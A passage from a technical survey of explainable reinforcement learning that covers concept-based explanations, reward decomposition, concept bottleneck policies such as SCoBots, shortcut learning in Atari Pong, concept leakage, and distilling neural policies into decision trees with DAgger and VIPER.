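Users often have a particular alternative to the agent's plan in mind. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) test the user's plan in the agent's model of the task, which can be a simulator. If the plan fails, the system looks for a missing precondition, something that must be true for an action to work. If the plan works but has a higher cost than the agent's, the system looks for the concept that raises the cost.

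One of their examples is a modified version of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent jumps over a skull to reach a key. A user asks why it doesn't simply walk left. In the simulator, that action fails, and the search for a reason goes as follows:

1. List every concept in the user's vocabulary that is false in the state where the action failed. Negated concepts such as "no skull on the left" also count.
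2. Take random walks from states in the two plans to collect similar states, and try the action in each.
3. Whenever the action works in a state where a listed concept is false, remove that concept, because the action evidently doesn't need it.
4. Report a concept that survives. If none does, report that the vocabulary is incomplete.

Here the surviving concept is "no skull on the left". If the user suggests attacking the skull instead, the system looks for the lowest cost of an action $a$ over all sampled states in which a set of concepts $c$ holds:

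$$C^{\text{abs}}(c, a) = \min\{\,C(s,a) : c \text{ is true in } s\,\}.$$

The answer is that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, whereas the agent's whole plan costs 20.

Because a concept may survive by luck, the system also computes how confident it is. Let $p$ be the current probability that a concept is a precondition, and $q$ the share of all sampled states in which it is true. If the action works in a state where the concept is true, and the concept is recognised without error, the new probability is

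$$\frac{p}{p + q(1-p)}.$$

Starting from $p = 0.5$, three successes raise the probability to 0.99 if the concept is true in 20% of states. If it is true in 90% of states, even ten successes raise it only to 0.74. All four of the system's answers for Montezuma's Revenge were correct, but its confidence in three of them was only about 0.5 because the preconditions in those three were true in almost every state.

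Building the vocabulary takes work. Thirteen graduate students played two variants of Sokoban and suggested a total of 63 concepts. The researchers kept 50, wrote scripts to find examples of each, and trained a classifier to recognise each one. The classifiers were over 99% accurate on average, but the games are small and orderly environments.

In one user study, 19 of 20 people preferred hearing the missing precondition to hearing only which action had failed. In another, people had to solve a Sokoban level in which pushing a box required turning on a switch. Those who saw the missing precondition after a mistake took 44 seconds on average, while those who saw a saliency map took 134. But the players were learning the rules of the game rather than how an agent chooses its actions. In the Sokoban tests, the researchers produced both the "agent's" plan and the alternative by playing the game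 themselves.

Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent reasons correctly with its model, and they warn that users may trust the agent too much if it doesn't. Many deep reinforcement learning agents have no explicit model of the task. A simulator can still show that a user's plan would fail, but the agent may have avoided that plan for another reason, or for no reason at all.

### Symbols as a shared language

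Several of the same researchers defend the general idea in a position paper, *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021). They argue that people need symbols to communicate with AI systems, whether or not the systems need them for their own reasoning. Without a shared vocabulary, people would have to learn the machine's internal representations, or the two sides would have to exchange raw data such as highlighted images and recordings of movement. Raw data can work for physical skills, but they expect it to overwhelm people in tasks that depend on explicit rules and goals.

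They also argue that people have to supply the symbols, since there is little reason to expect a machine's own abstractions to match human ones. The system then has to learn how its users apply each word, detect when a word is missing, and ask for it. An agent that outperforms people may also have to teach them new concepts, as researchers tried to do in the chess study with grandmasters.

The argument for symbols as a means of communication is convincing. But Kambhampati and colleagues want the symbolic interface to work whatever happens inside the agent, and in the long run they imagine it as a "symbolic persona". They suggest that people may have evolved something similar to talk to each other. An interface independent of the agent's reasoning can give clear and plausible accounts that have little to do with that reasoning, so it needs a test of whether the accounts are true.

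### Describing and steering a network controller

Kambhampati and colleagues want people to use the same symbols to give advice. *SYMBXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) does something close to this for agents that manage mobile phone networks. Its system translates an agent's states and actions into first-order logic, a formal language with predicates, objects and phrases such as "for all". For example, *inc(users, Q4)* means that the number of connected users has risen and is in the top quarter of its range. The system then counts how often each symbolic action occurs and draws a graph of which actions follow which.

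For an agent that divides radio capacity between three types of traffic, this graph can have at most 180 nodes, compared with 31,752 in an earlier method that used the raw numbers. The descriptions also showed that a version of the agent trained to favour traffic that needs short delays handled that traffic only slightly better than a version trained to favour high data rates. The researchers concluded that changing the weights in the reward was not enough.

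Operators can use the same terms to steer an agent. When the agent proposes an action, SymbXRL looks up similar past states in its symbolic record and may substitute an action that led to more reward there. Duttagupta and colleagues tried this on an agent that decides which of seven users to serve at each moment. The median total reward rose by 11.76%, compared with 0.07% for METIS, a method based on decision trees. They then prohibited the agent from serving user 6 for about 500 steps. The reward fell quickly when they only deleted that user from the agent's choices, but it rose above the unrestricted agent's when SymbXRL chose permitted actions from the record. Steering also allowed an agent trained for 68 episodes to catch up with one trained for 205.

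So the symbolic record is useful for control, but this is weak evidence that it explains the network, because steering overrides the network's choices without changing how it makes them. The researchers also didn't test the same look-up on unrounded numbers, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the symbols. They judged the quality of the explanations themselves, without a user study, and acknowledge that sorting numbers into a few ranges loses detail.

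### Splitting the value of an action into named parts

Users can also name the outcomes an agent cares about. In reward decomposition, designers split the reward into meaningful types, such as fuel costs and crash penalties, and the agent learns a separate Q-function $Q_c$ for each type $c$. It chooses the action with the highest sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, explains a preference for action $a_1$ over $a_2$ by the difference $\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$ for each reward component $c$. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from the Atari game Gopher. Moving left without firing was worth 0.396 more than moving left while firing in rewards for dealing with the gopher, and 0.047 less in rewards connected with the ground, so the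 agent chose it because of the gopher.

A full list of differences is hard to read when there are many reward types, so Juozapaitis and colleagues keep only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose a lunar lander prefers firing its main engine to doing nothing. Firing is better by 5 for avoiding a crash, 3 for landing safely and 1 for touching the ground with its legs, but worse by 4 for fuel and 2 for its angle. The first two advantages add up to 8, which outweighs the disadvantages' total of 6, so the explanation can omit the legs.

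Unlike the other methods in this section, reward decomposition requires changes to training, and the choice of training method matters. An older method called HRA trains each part as if the agent would later act for that part alone:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a').$$

In a small grid world, this left an agent standing just below a treasure and walking into a wall until the game ended. The "gold" part predicted that the agent could still fetch some gold, while the "treasure" part predicted that it could still take the treasure. Both predictions made waiting look attractive, although the agent never acted on either. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every part with the action that is best overall:

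$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow r_c + \gamma Q_c(s',a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a').$$

They proved that this converges to the correct parts when the agent stores its values in a table. The proof doesn't cover deep networks.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses HRA and reports that the agent learned a driving task about as well as an ordinary one, but good performance doesn't guarantee correct parts either. A third training method values actions as if the agent would keep making random exploratory moves. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) found in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* that an agent trained this way in a strategy game predicted heavy penalties for harming its allies even when it attacked enemies.

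The agent adds up the parts to choose its action, so they show which of them decided the choice, even when they are wrong as predictions. But they don't show what in the scene made the "gopher" value high. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) describes a variant that splits the value by future time step instead, so users can see when the agent expects its rewards.

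### When the vocabulary lacks the right concept

If the Pong vocabulary had no word for "approaching", a ball above the paddle in the upper half would sometimes be paired with the action "up" and sometimes with "stay". No formula could separate the two cases, and this contradiction would show that a concept was missing. The search used by Sreedharan and colleagues can also reveal a missing concept, because it runs out of candidates when no concept on the list fits. They suggest showing the user a saliency map to prompt ideas for a new concept, which the system would then test like any other.

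The alarm fails if the list contains a convincing substitute. Suppose the list includes "the opponent's paddle is returning to the centre", and the opponent always does this while the ball is flying towards the agent. The system would then report that the agent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and the opponent is returning to the centre. This description is correct in every recorded state, even if the network ignores the opponent. A user who relied on it would make wrong predictions against an opponent that moves differently.

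A correct description of behaviour can therefore leave out its cause. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that Hayes and Shah's method doesn't try to answer why an agent chooses an action. Here too, changing the game could show whether the opponent's paddle affects what the agent does. Sreedharan and colleagues' random walks separate some concepts that usually occur together, but they test what makes an action work in the game rather than why the agent chooses it.

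The vocabulary may also contain a concept that the agent lacks. In *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture*, Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues studied an agent in the strategy game StarCraft II that could go to a green beacon for a small reward or an orange one for a large reward. It always headed straight for the orange beacon if there was one, even when the green one was in the way and running into it ended the round early. An expert would describe the green beacon as "blocking" and go around it. The researchers could not tell from behaviour alone whether the agent failed to recognise blocking or just didn't know how to go around.

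To find out, they had to look inside the network. In one of its later layers, the activity for blocked and unblocked routes overlapped completely, so they concluded that the agent had no concept of blocking. But that layer only determines the type of action, such as a click, while other layers determine where to click. Going around the green beacon would mean clicking somewhere else, so the concept could still be present in layers they didn't examine.

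## What happens when a policy must decide through named concepts?

Probes and behavioural descriptions can name a concept the agent doesn't use. A concept bottleneck avoids this by making the agent choose its action using only a list of named concepts. The list then contains everything the choice can depend on, provided the concept values carry only the information their names suggest.

### Two maps instead of one

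A concept bottleneck splits the policy into two functions:

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s)).$$

The concept predictor $g$ maps a state to concept values, and $f$ maps those values to an action or a probability for each action. In Pong, $g$ might turn the latest frames into "vertical distance from paddle to ball: 12" and "ball approaching: yes", and $f$ would turn these values into "up".

Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, describe the usual way to train both parts together, which is to minimise a combined loss:

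$$L = L^{\text{RL}} + \lambda_C L^C.$$

The first term falls as the agent earns more reward, the second falls as the concept values get closer to their labels, and $\lambda_C$ sets how much the labels count. Alternatively, researchers can train $g$ on labelled states, freeze it, and then train $f$ by reinforcement learning.

A user can overwrite a concept value while the agent is running, which researchers call a concept intervention. If $g$ misjudges the ball's height, entering the right height should correct the paddle's movement. If it doesn't, $f$ is at fault, and $f$ is often still an unreadable neural network.

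### SCoBots, stage by stage

Delfosse and colleagues designed SCoBots for tasks in which relations between objects matter as much as the objects' own attributes. A bird classifier can work with concepts such as wing colour, but a Pong player needs to know where the ball is relative to the paddle. They build the policy in four steps:

1. An object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects. Each object has properties such as its class, size, colour, and current and previous position.
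2. A relation extractor applies fixed formulas to the list. These compute distances along each axis, speeds, and the point where one object's path meets another object. People can add or remove formulas.
3. An action selector, a network with two layers of 64 units, learns by reinforcement learning to choose an action from the relations.
4. VIPER, a method for extracting trees, distils the action selector into a decision tree.

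The first two steps are semantic augmentation, and the last produces a symbolic surrogate. If the tree plays instead of the network, a reader can trace a choice from the objects to the joystick action. In one frame of the game Skiing, for example, the tree steers right because the skier is more than 15 pixels horizontally from the left flag.

The relations were more important for the trees than for the networks. Without them, the trees did worse in six of nine Atari games, while the networks did clearly worse in only one. A network can subtract the paddle's height from the ball's height by itself, but a tree that compares one number at a time with a threshold needs a long series of tests to do the same.

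The table shows average scores for five of the nine games after 20 million frames of training. "Guided" means the researchers removed concepts they considered unnecessary and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | Agent using pixels | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
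| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance much here, but the agents using pixels were a weak baseline. In an older version of the games, which doesn't randomly repeat the agent's last action, pixel agents scored 13,297 in Kangaroo with the same amount of training. Guidance can also lower scores. In Boxing, the researchers removed the fighters' previous positions, among other things, and the guided agents scored 28 points lower than the unguided ones.

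### The shortcut in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues read the tree of an unguided SCoBot that had learned Pong and found that the agent chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's code makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation between the two heights was 99.6%, and the rank correlations were 99.5% (Spearman) and 96.4% (Kendall). The opponent's paddle may even be a more reliable guide than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

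The agents that played from pixels had the same fault, although their importance maps highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

To test this, the researchers took agents trained on the normal game and made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. A missing paddle is also an unfamiliar input, so this test alone doesn't prove what the agents relied on. In a second version of the game, the opponent stays visible but stops moving after returning the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that the program does this by writing the opponent's previous height back into the game's memory whenever the ball is flying towards the agent. Performance dropped in this version too, which is hard to explain unless the agents used the opponent's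 paddle to locate the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training new SCoBots, which could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent. The new agents averaged 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 for the agents that could use the opponent's position, so the shortcut had brought no advantage and could not be detected from the score.

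In this case, researchers suspected the problem from reading the tree and confirmed it by changing the game. The named concepts were most useful for the repair, because a person can delete "opponent's paddle" from a list of concepts but can't easily find and remove it from a network's weights.

Another fix kept the opponent on the list and added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. With this reward, agents that had just started learning hit a winning shot about every 820 steps, compared with every 2,230 for random play, and they did not come to rely on the opponent.

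### Writing rewards in concepts

In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor and free her joey. Punching the monkeys on the bottom floor brings more points in total, so agents learn to stay there and punch. Their scores look good, but they never complete the level.

Delfosse and colleagues used the object list to write an additional reward. Their code uses the mother's height to determine which floor she is on, rewards moving left on even floors and right on odd ones, and adds a smaller reward for moving up. With this reward, guided SCoBots reached the joey every time.

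These agents had maximised a reward that was wrong, whereas in Pong the agent had mistaken one object for another. The new reward more or less specifies the route, so it shows that named concepts make rewards easier to write, not that agents understand the game better.

Rewards written in concepts can also go wrong. In Skiing, the researchers first rewarded the skier for its position relative to the two flags of the next gate. The skier learned to stop between the flags, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed.

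### Finding the objects

In these experiments, Delfosse and colleagues gave the SCoBots objects read from the game's memory rather than detected on the screen. They used OCAtari, a tool that makes almost no errors but works only in the emulator. They also simulated a poorer detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. With this detector, SCoBots that kept the network as their action selector learned about as well as with OCAtari in every game except Kangaroo.

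*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* reports a harder test, in which a neural network had to find the objects in the frames. The network learns by reconstructing each frame from separate objects and a background. Other components then sort the objects into classes and track them from frame to frame. The table gives the average scores of the best of four configurations in each case.

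| Source of objects | Pong, network | Pong, rules | Boxing, network | Boxing, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game memory | 19.0 | 15.0 | 97.0 | 91.2 |
| Learned extractor | 16.8 | 14.4 | 65.0 | 51.8 |

The Pong score of 14.4 is weak evidence that the game is almost unaffected, because the other three configurations with learned objects and rules all scored below −3 and each average comes from only five games. In Boxing, the learned extractor lowered the network's score by about a third and the rules' score by more than 40%. The researchers attribute such losses to errors that accumulate from one stage to the next. For Skiing, they tested only the extractor, which labelled many trees as the skier.

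A list of objects can't describe every scene. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent has to find its way through a maze, which Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge their concepts can't describe.

### Object lists don't end shortcuts

Blüml and colleagues looked in other games for shortcuts like the one in Pong. They built HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games. Most of the variations make a game easier or change only its appearance, so a lower score is unlikely to mean the task has become harder. In one version of Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a busy road, all the cars stand still.

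To check that the variations were easier, the researchers had about 130 people each practise one game for 10 to 15 minutes and then play both the original and a variation. On average, people did better on the variation in 13 of 15 games. Agents that played from pixels did much worse in most of the variations, although they had trained on the originals for 200 million frames.

SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. Colour changes had little effect on any of the object-based agents, as expected, since they receive positions instead of pixels. But most gameplay changes still caused large drops.

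Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, explain why. An object list includes both the ball and the opponent's paddle but doesn't break the correlation between them. They propose a method that recovers a game's causal rules by fitting equations to changes in its memory. In Pong, however, the same correlation led the method to infer that the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed, a rule that is simpler than the real one and almost always fits. The researchers suggest correcting such errors by changing the ball's speed and checking whether the paddle's movement changes with it.

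### Information that gets past the names

Suppose $g$ outputs the probability that the ball is above the paddle, and users read any value above 0.5 as "yes". During training, $g$ might come to output 0.95 when the opponent's paddle is high and 0.75 when it is low. The answer "yes" is correct in both cases, but $f$ can use the difference to infer where the opponent is. A user who reads "ball above paddle: yes" would not notice that the value also carries this information.

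Researchers call this concept leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much $A$ reveals about $B$. If $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ is the value the network passes on and $Y$ is the correct output, there are two kinds of leakage:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y) \quad \text{(task leakage)}, \qquad I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j) \quad \text{(inter-concept leakage)}.$$

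In other words, the network's version of a concept reveals more about the correct output, or about another concept, than the true value would.

A concept that a network predicts accurately can still leak, meaning that it also encodes unrelated information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of an image classifier whose concept "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps it predict the label "male". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes a sufficient representation, which contains all the information about a concept, from a minimal one, which contains nothing else. Training on concept labels encourages only sufficiency. If researchers train both parts of a policy together, the reward term also favours any change to $g$ that helps $f$ earn more reward, whether or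 not the change fits the concepts' names.

One remedy is to train $g$ separately and round each concept to 0 or 1 before $f$ receives it. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), this rules out leakage by definition. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests for models that may leak. One shuffles the concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance (10% with ten classes) if the model relies on their meaning. The other replaces the model's own concept values with the true ones. If accuracy drops, the model was using something besides the concepts. An older model that passes unrounded values to its final stage leaked strongly. These results come from image classifiers, so they show how policies could leak but not how much they do.

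Some models also let information bypass the concepts openly, through a residual channel that gives $f$ a second input of unnamed features $\psi(s)$. The action is then $f(g(s), \psi(s))$. Delfosse and colleagues mention an earlier concept-based policy for teams of agents that offers this channel as an option. SCoBots don't have one. An optional link in SCoBots passes properties such as an object's height directly to the action selector, but these properties also have names. Fixed formulas compute the relations, so that stage can't learn to encode extra information in them.

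Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful. A classifier can't reliably recognise reptiles if "scales" is missing from its list of concepts, and real lists are rarely complete. A strict bottleneck then loses accuracy, whereas a leaky one can still perform well and respond correctly to interventions if its training includes cases where every concept has its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain a model's predictions, whether or not the model leaks.

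This argument is good if the main aim is an accurate model that people can correct, but weaker if the aim is to find out why an agent acts. Deleting the opponent from the list of concepts repaired the Pong agents because the opponent's position could not affect the action any other way. With a residual channel, the opponent would have disappeared from the explanation, but its position might still have affected how the paddle moved.

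### The cost of labels

A learned concept predictor needs labelled examples, and reinforcement learning can involve millions or billions of states. In many games, a program can label all the states automatically, but for driving on real roads, people would have to label them.

Ye and colleagues developed LICORICE to reduce the number of labels. It spreads a fixed budget over several rounds, because a beginner's games don't include many of the situations that a better player will meet. Each round has four steps:

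1. The current policy plays, and the algorithm keeps a random selection of the states, since consecutive frames are almost identical.
2. It trains several concept predictors on the labels collected so far and requests labels for the states on which they disagree most.
3. It trains $g$ on all the labels.
4. It freezes $g$ and continues to train $f$ by reinforcement learning.

For concepts with distinct categories, the disagreement between $N$ predictors $\tilde{g}_i$ is the share that did not choose the most popular answer:

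$$\alpha(s) = 1 - \max_c \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} [\tilde{g}_i(s) = c].$$

If three of five predictors output "door open" and two output "door closed", $\alpha$ is 0.4. If all five outputs are the same, $\alpha$ is 0 and a label would probably add little.

LICORICE greatly reduced the number of labels needed, to at most 500 in three simple environments and at most 5,000 in Boxing and Pong, with no loss of performance. But these labels came from the games' code or memory. People would make mistakes and might disagree about less clear-cut concepts. The researchers also tried labelling with GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, which worked well in some environments and poorly in others.

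*CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids human labels by having a vision-language model outline the relevant objects. Because the outlines are often wrong, the robot policy learns to predict them but doesn't have to act on them. The policy succeeded in 80% of attempts with a real robot arm, but without a strict bottleneck, we can't tell from the outlines what its actions depend on.

### Choosing the concepts

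Someone also has to choose which concepts the policy uses. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) automates this choice. A concept counts as relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse states that call for different actions.

In a simple example, an agent moves around a ring of four positions, numbered 1 to 4. At each step it can stay or move one position either way, and it earns a reward of 1 if the step begins in position 1 or 3, and 0 otherwise. If its only concept is "the number is even", it can learn to stay on odd numbers and move on even ones, which is the best possible policy. With a random start and a discount factor of 0.9, its average return is 9.5. If its only concept is "the number is divisible by three", it cannot distinguish positions 1, 2 and 4, so it must choose the same action in all three, although it should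 stay in position 1 and move in the other two. Its best average return is then 9.1.

To measure such confusion, Raman and colleagues take the largest difference between the Q-values of two states that have the same concept values:

$$\epsilon(g) = \max_{s,s'\,:\,g(s)=g(s')} \ \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|.$$

They prove that the return of the best policy based on these concepts is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ below the optimal return. This guarantee is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it allows a loss of 200, while the best and worst possible scores in Pong are just 42 points apart.

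The selection algorithm is more practical. It estimates Q-values from an agent that has already learned the task, then chooses a fixed number of concepts that distinguish states with different Q-values. These concepts must also distinguish most pairs of states in which that agent chooses different actions. In the experiments, the algorithm chose a quarter of the available concepts. With error-free concept values, it beat three simpler selection methods in four of five environments, by margins from 5% in Boxing to 159% in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole. It did poorly in Pong, but did well there when a network predicted the concepts. In the experiments with predicted concepts, the researchers left the predictions unrounded to preserve information, which leaves room for leakage.

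The 228 candidate concepts for Pong include the position and speed of the opponent's paddle. The selection rule does not favour the ball over this paddle, because in ordinary games their heights separate states in almost the same way. The rule identifies concepts that help predict good actions under the training conditions, and in Pong these include the shortcut. Somebody still has to decide which concepts the agent may use.

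### Clusters without names

One way to avoid the work of choosing and labelling concepts is to take them from the network itself. *Prism* does this for Go by sorting positions into 64 clusters and giving the policy only the number of the current position's cluster. The best agent won 99% of its games against the program GnuGo, about as many as the same agent without a bottleneck.

Two experiments tested whether the clusters affect the agent's play. In one, replacing a position's cluster number with another changed the agent's move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. In the other, the agent played a random legal move whenever the position belonged to a certain cluster. Doing this for cluster 16, which accounts for 15.4% of positions, reduced the agent's win rate from 100% to 51.8%. Doing it for cluster 47, which accounts for 33%, reduced the win rate only to 90.6%, so a cluster's importance doesn't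 depend only on how often it occurs.

These results show that the cluster numbers control the agent's moves, which is almost inevitable because the policy receives no other input. The results don't show what cluster 16 means, and no one has named it.

There is also reason to doubt that the clusters correspond to ideas about Go, because they changed when the clustering was repeated from different random starting points. The adjusted Rand index between runs was 0.214, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. This index doesn't depend on how the clusters are numbered, so the low score means that many positions were grouped differently from run to run. Normalised mutual information, another measure of agreement, was higher at 0.587, which suggests that part of the structure is stable.

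Winning isn't good evidence either, because one of the agents put every position into the same cluster and still won 98% of its games with a fixed strategy that ignored the board. In the Atari game Breakout, the right move depends on the direction of the ball. The clusters didn't capture the ball's motion, and the agent's reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the same as for random play.

These clusters are not yet human concepts, if a concept is a property that a person can name. A cluster could become one if someone looked at examples from it, proposed a name such as "my group is about to be captured", and showed that the name predicts which new positions fall in it. Ahmed and colleagues required this kind of evidence before naming the features of their robot policy.

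## How is a neural policy turned into a decision tree?

A concept bottleneck gives an agent readable inputs but often leaves a neural network to turn them into an action. A decision tree can replace that network or approximate a whole policy. Most researchers fit the tree with CART, a 1984 algorithm that works from a table of states and the action the neural network (the teacher) chose in each. CART tries every feature and threshold, splits the states in two using the pair that best separates the actions, and repeats this on each group.

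The Gini impurity is a common measure of how mixed a group is. It equals $1 - \sum_a p_a^2$, where $p_a$ is the share of states with action $a$. If a table has ten Pong frames, five labelled "up" and five "down", its impurity is 0.5. The test "ball more than 4 pixels above the paddle" puts four "up" frames in one group, with an impurity of 0, and the other six frames in a second group, with an impurity of 0.28. The weighted average is 0.17, so the test is good. CART never changes a test it has chosen, so it can miss a smaller tree that would do just as well.

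### Copying recorded games

The simplest method is to record the teacher's games and run CART on them. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* did this for 13 Atari games. On recorded games left out of the training data, the tree chose the teacher's action in 90% of frames in Pong and 58% in Boxing. But the trees never played the games themselves, so we can't tell from these figures whether they could.

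Playing is harder because a tree's mistakes change the frames it receives next. If a tree moves the paddle slightly too late, the paddle ends up lower than the teacher would ever leave it. The training data contain no such frames, so the tree's next action is little better than a guess, and the paddle may drift further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how bad this can get. Let $J$ be the expected total cost of a game with $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the copy's error rate on the teacher's own states. Then

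$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the teacher and $\hat\pi$ the copy. One factor of $T$ is there because the copy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and the other because that mistake can spoil all the remaining steps. With 100 steps and one error per 1,000 states, a copy whose mistakes had no consequences would make 0.1 mistakes per game on average. The bound allows 10, and in some tasks the cost really does grow with the square of the game's length.

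### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects training states from the copy's games while still taking the labels from the teacher:

1. The teacher plays, and the researchers record each state with the teacher's action.
2. They fit a first copy to these records.
3. The copy plays. For every state it reaches, the researchers run the teacher and record what the teacher would have done there.
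4. They add the new records to the old ones, fit a new copy to all of them, and return to step 3.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, they keep the copy that does best in validation.

If the first tree leaves the paddle at the bottom of the screen, those frames enter the data with the label "up", and the next tree can learn to recover. This takes many labels, which are easier to get from a neural network than from a person. In some versions the teacher also chooses some of the moves in later rounds, because early trees make many mistakes and visit states that a better tree would never reach. But letting the tree play alone after the first round often works best.

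Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, one of the copies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

$\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve on the states from all rounds. The number $u$ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small, and the reward lost relative to the teacher grows only in proportion to $T$. In a task such as balancing a pole, however, one mistake may forfeit all later reward, so $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is then no better than for plain copying.

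### VIPER, line by line

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to concentrate on states where a wrong action greatly reduces future reward, which it identifies using the teacher's Q-function. The algorithm takes as input the teacher $\pi^*$, its Q-function $Q^*$, the number of rounds $N$ and the number of games per round $M$.

1. Start with an empty dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and let the teacher be the first player, $\hat\pi_0 = \pi^*$.
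2. In round $i$, let $\hat\pi_{i-1}$ play $M$ games, and label every state $s$ it visits with the teacher's action $\pi^*(s)$.
3. Add these pairs to $\mathcal{D}$.
4. Draw a new dataset $\mathcal{D}'$ from $\mathcal{D}$, choosing each pair with a probability proportional to the state's weight
$$\tilde\ell(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a).$$
5. Fit a tree $\hat\pi_i$ to $\mathcal{D}'$ with CART.
6. After $N$ rounds, return the tree that does best in validation.

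Everything except step 4 is DAgger applied to trees. The weight of a state is the teacher's expected return minus its expected return after the worst action. When the ball is about to arrive slightly above the paddle and $Q^*$ is 0.7 for "up" and −0.9 for "down", the weight is 1.6. When the ball has just left the paddle and the Q-values lie between 0.29 and 0.31, the weight is 0.02. VIPER therefore draws the first frame 80 times as often, so CART uses its limited number of tests mainly on frames where the choice of action matters. Because the weights only change how often states are drawn, CART itself doesn't need to be modified.

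The weight is based on how much return the tree's action loses compared with the teacher's. In a state $s$, where the tree chooses $\hat\pi(s)$, this loss is $V^*(s) - Q^*(s, \hat\pi(s))$. Bastani and colleagues prove that these losses, added up over the states the tree visits, equal the difference in return between teacher and tree. VIPER can't weight its data by the exact loss, which depends on the tree it is about to fit, so it uses the loss from the worst possible action instead. Using exact or worst-case losses rather than counting errors removes the factor $u$ from the guarantee. But the guarantee requires a kind of loss function that trees don't have, so for trees VIPER is only a well-motivated heuristic.

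When a teacher outputs probabilities and has no Q-function, Bastani and colleagues replace $Q^*(s,a)$ with $\log \pi^*(s,a)$. If the teacher chooses "up" with probability 0.98 and "down" with probability 0.01, the weight is $\log(0.98/0.01)$, or about 4.6. This substitution comes from a type of training in which the log probabilities track the Q-values. Other teachers may strongly favor one action even when the choice has little effect on the total reward. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) instead uses the gap between the teacher's two highest action scores, and cautions that the result is not an exact reproduction of VIPER.

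### Agreeing almost everywhere and failing

Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show why counting disagreements can be misleading. Imagine a corridor with positions from −9 to 9. The agent starts at 0 and has 30 steps. At −8, the action "down" leads to a prize of 30. Position 9, at the far right, gives 29.5. Every other position gives nothing, and an action that isn't available in a position ends the game. (The original example has a corridor of any length.)

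The teacher walks left to −8 and goes down. Compare two very simple copies, one that always goes left and one that always goes right:

| Policy | Positions visited | Agreement with teacher | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0 to −8, then the prize | – | 30 |
| Always left | 0 to −9 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 to 9 | 1 of 10 | 29.5 |

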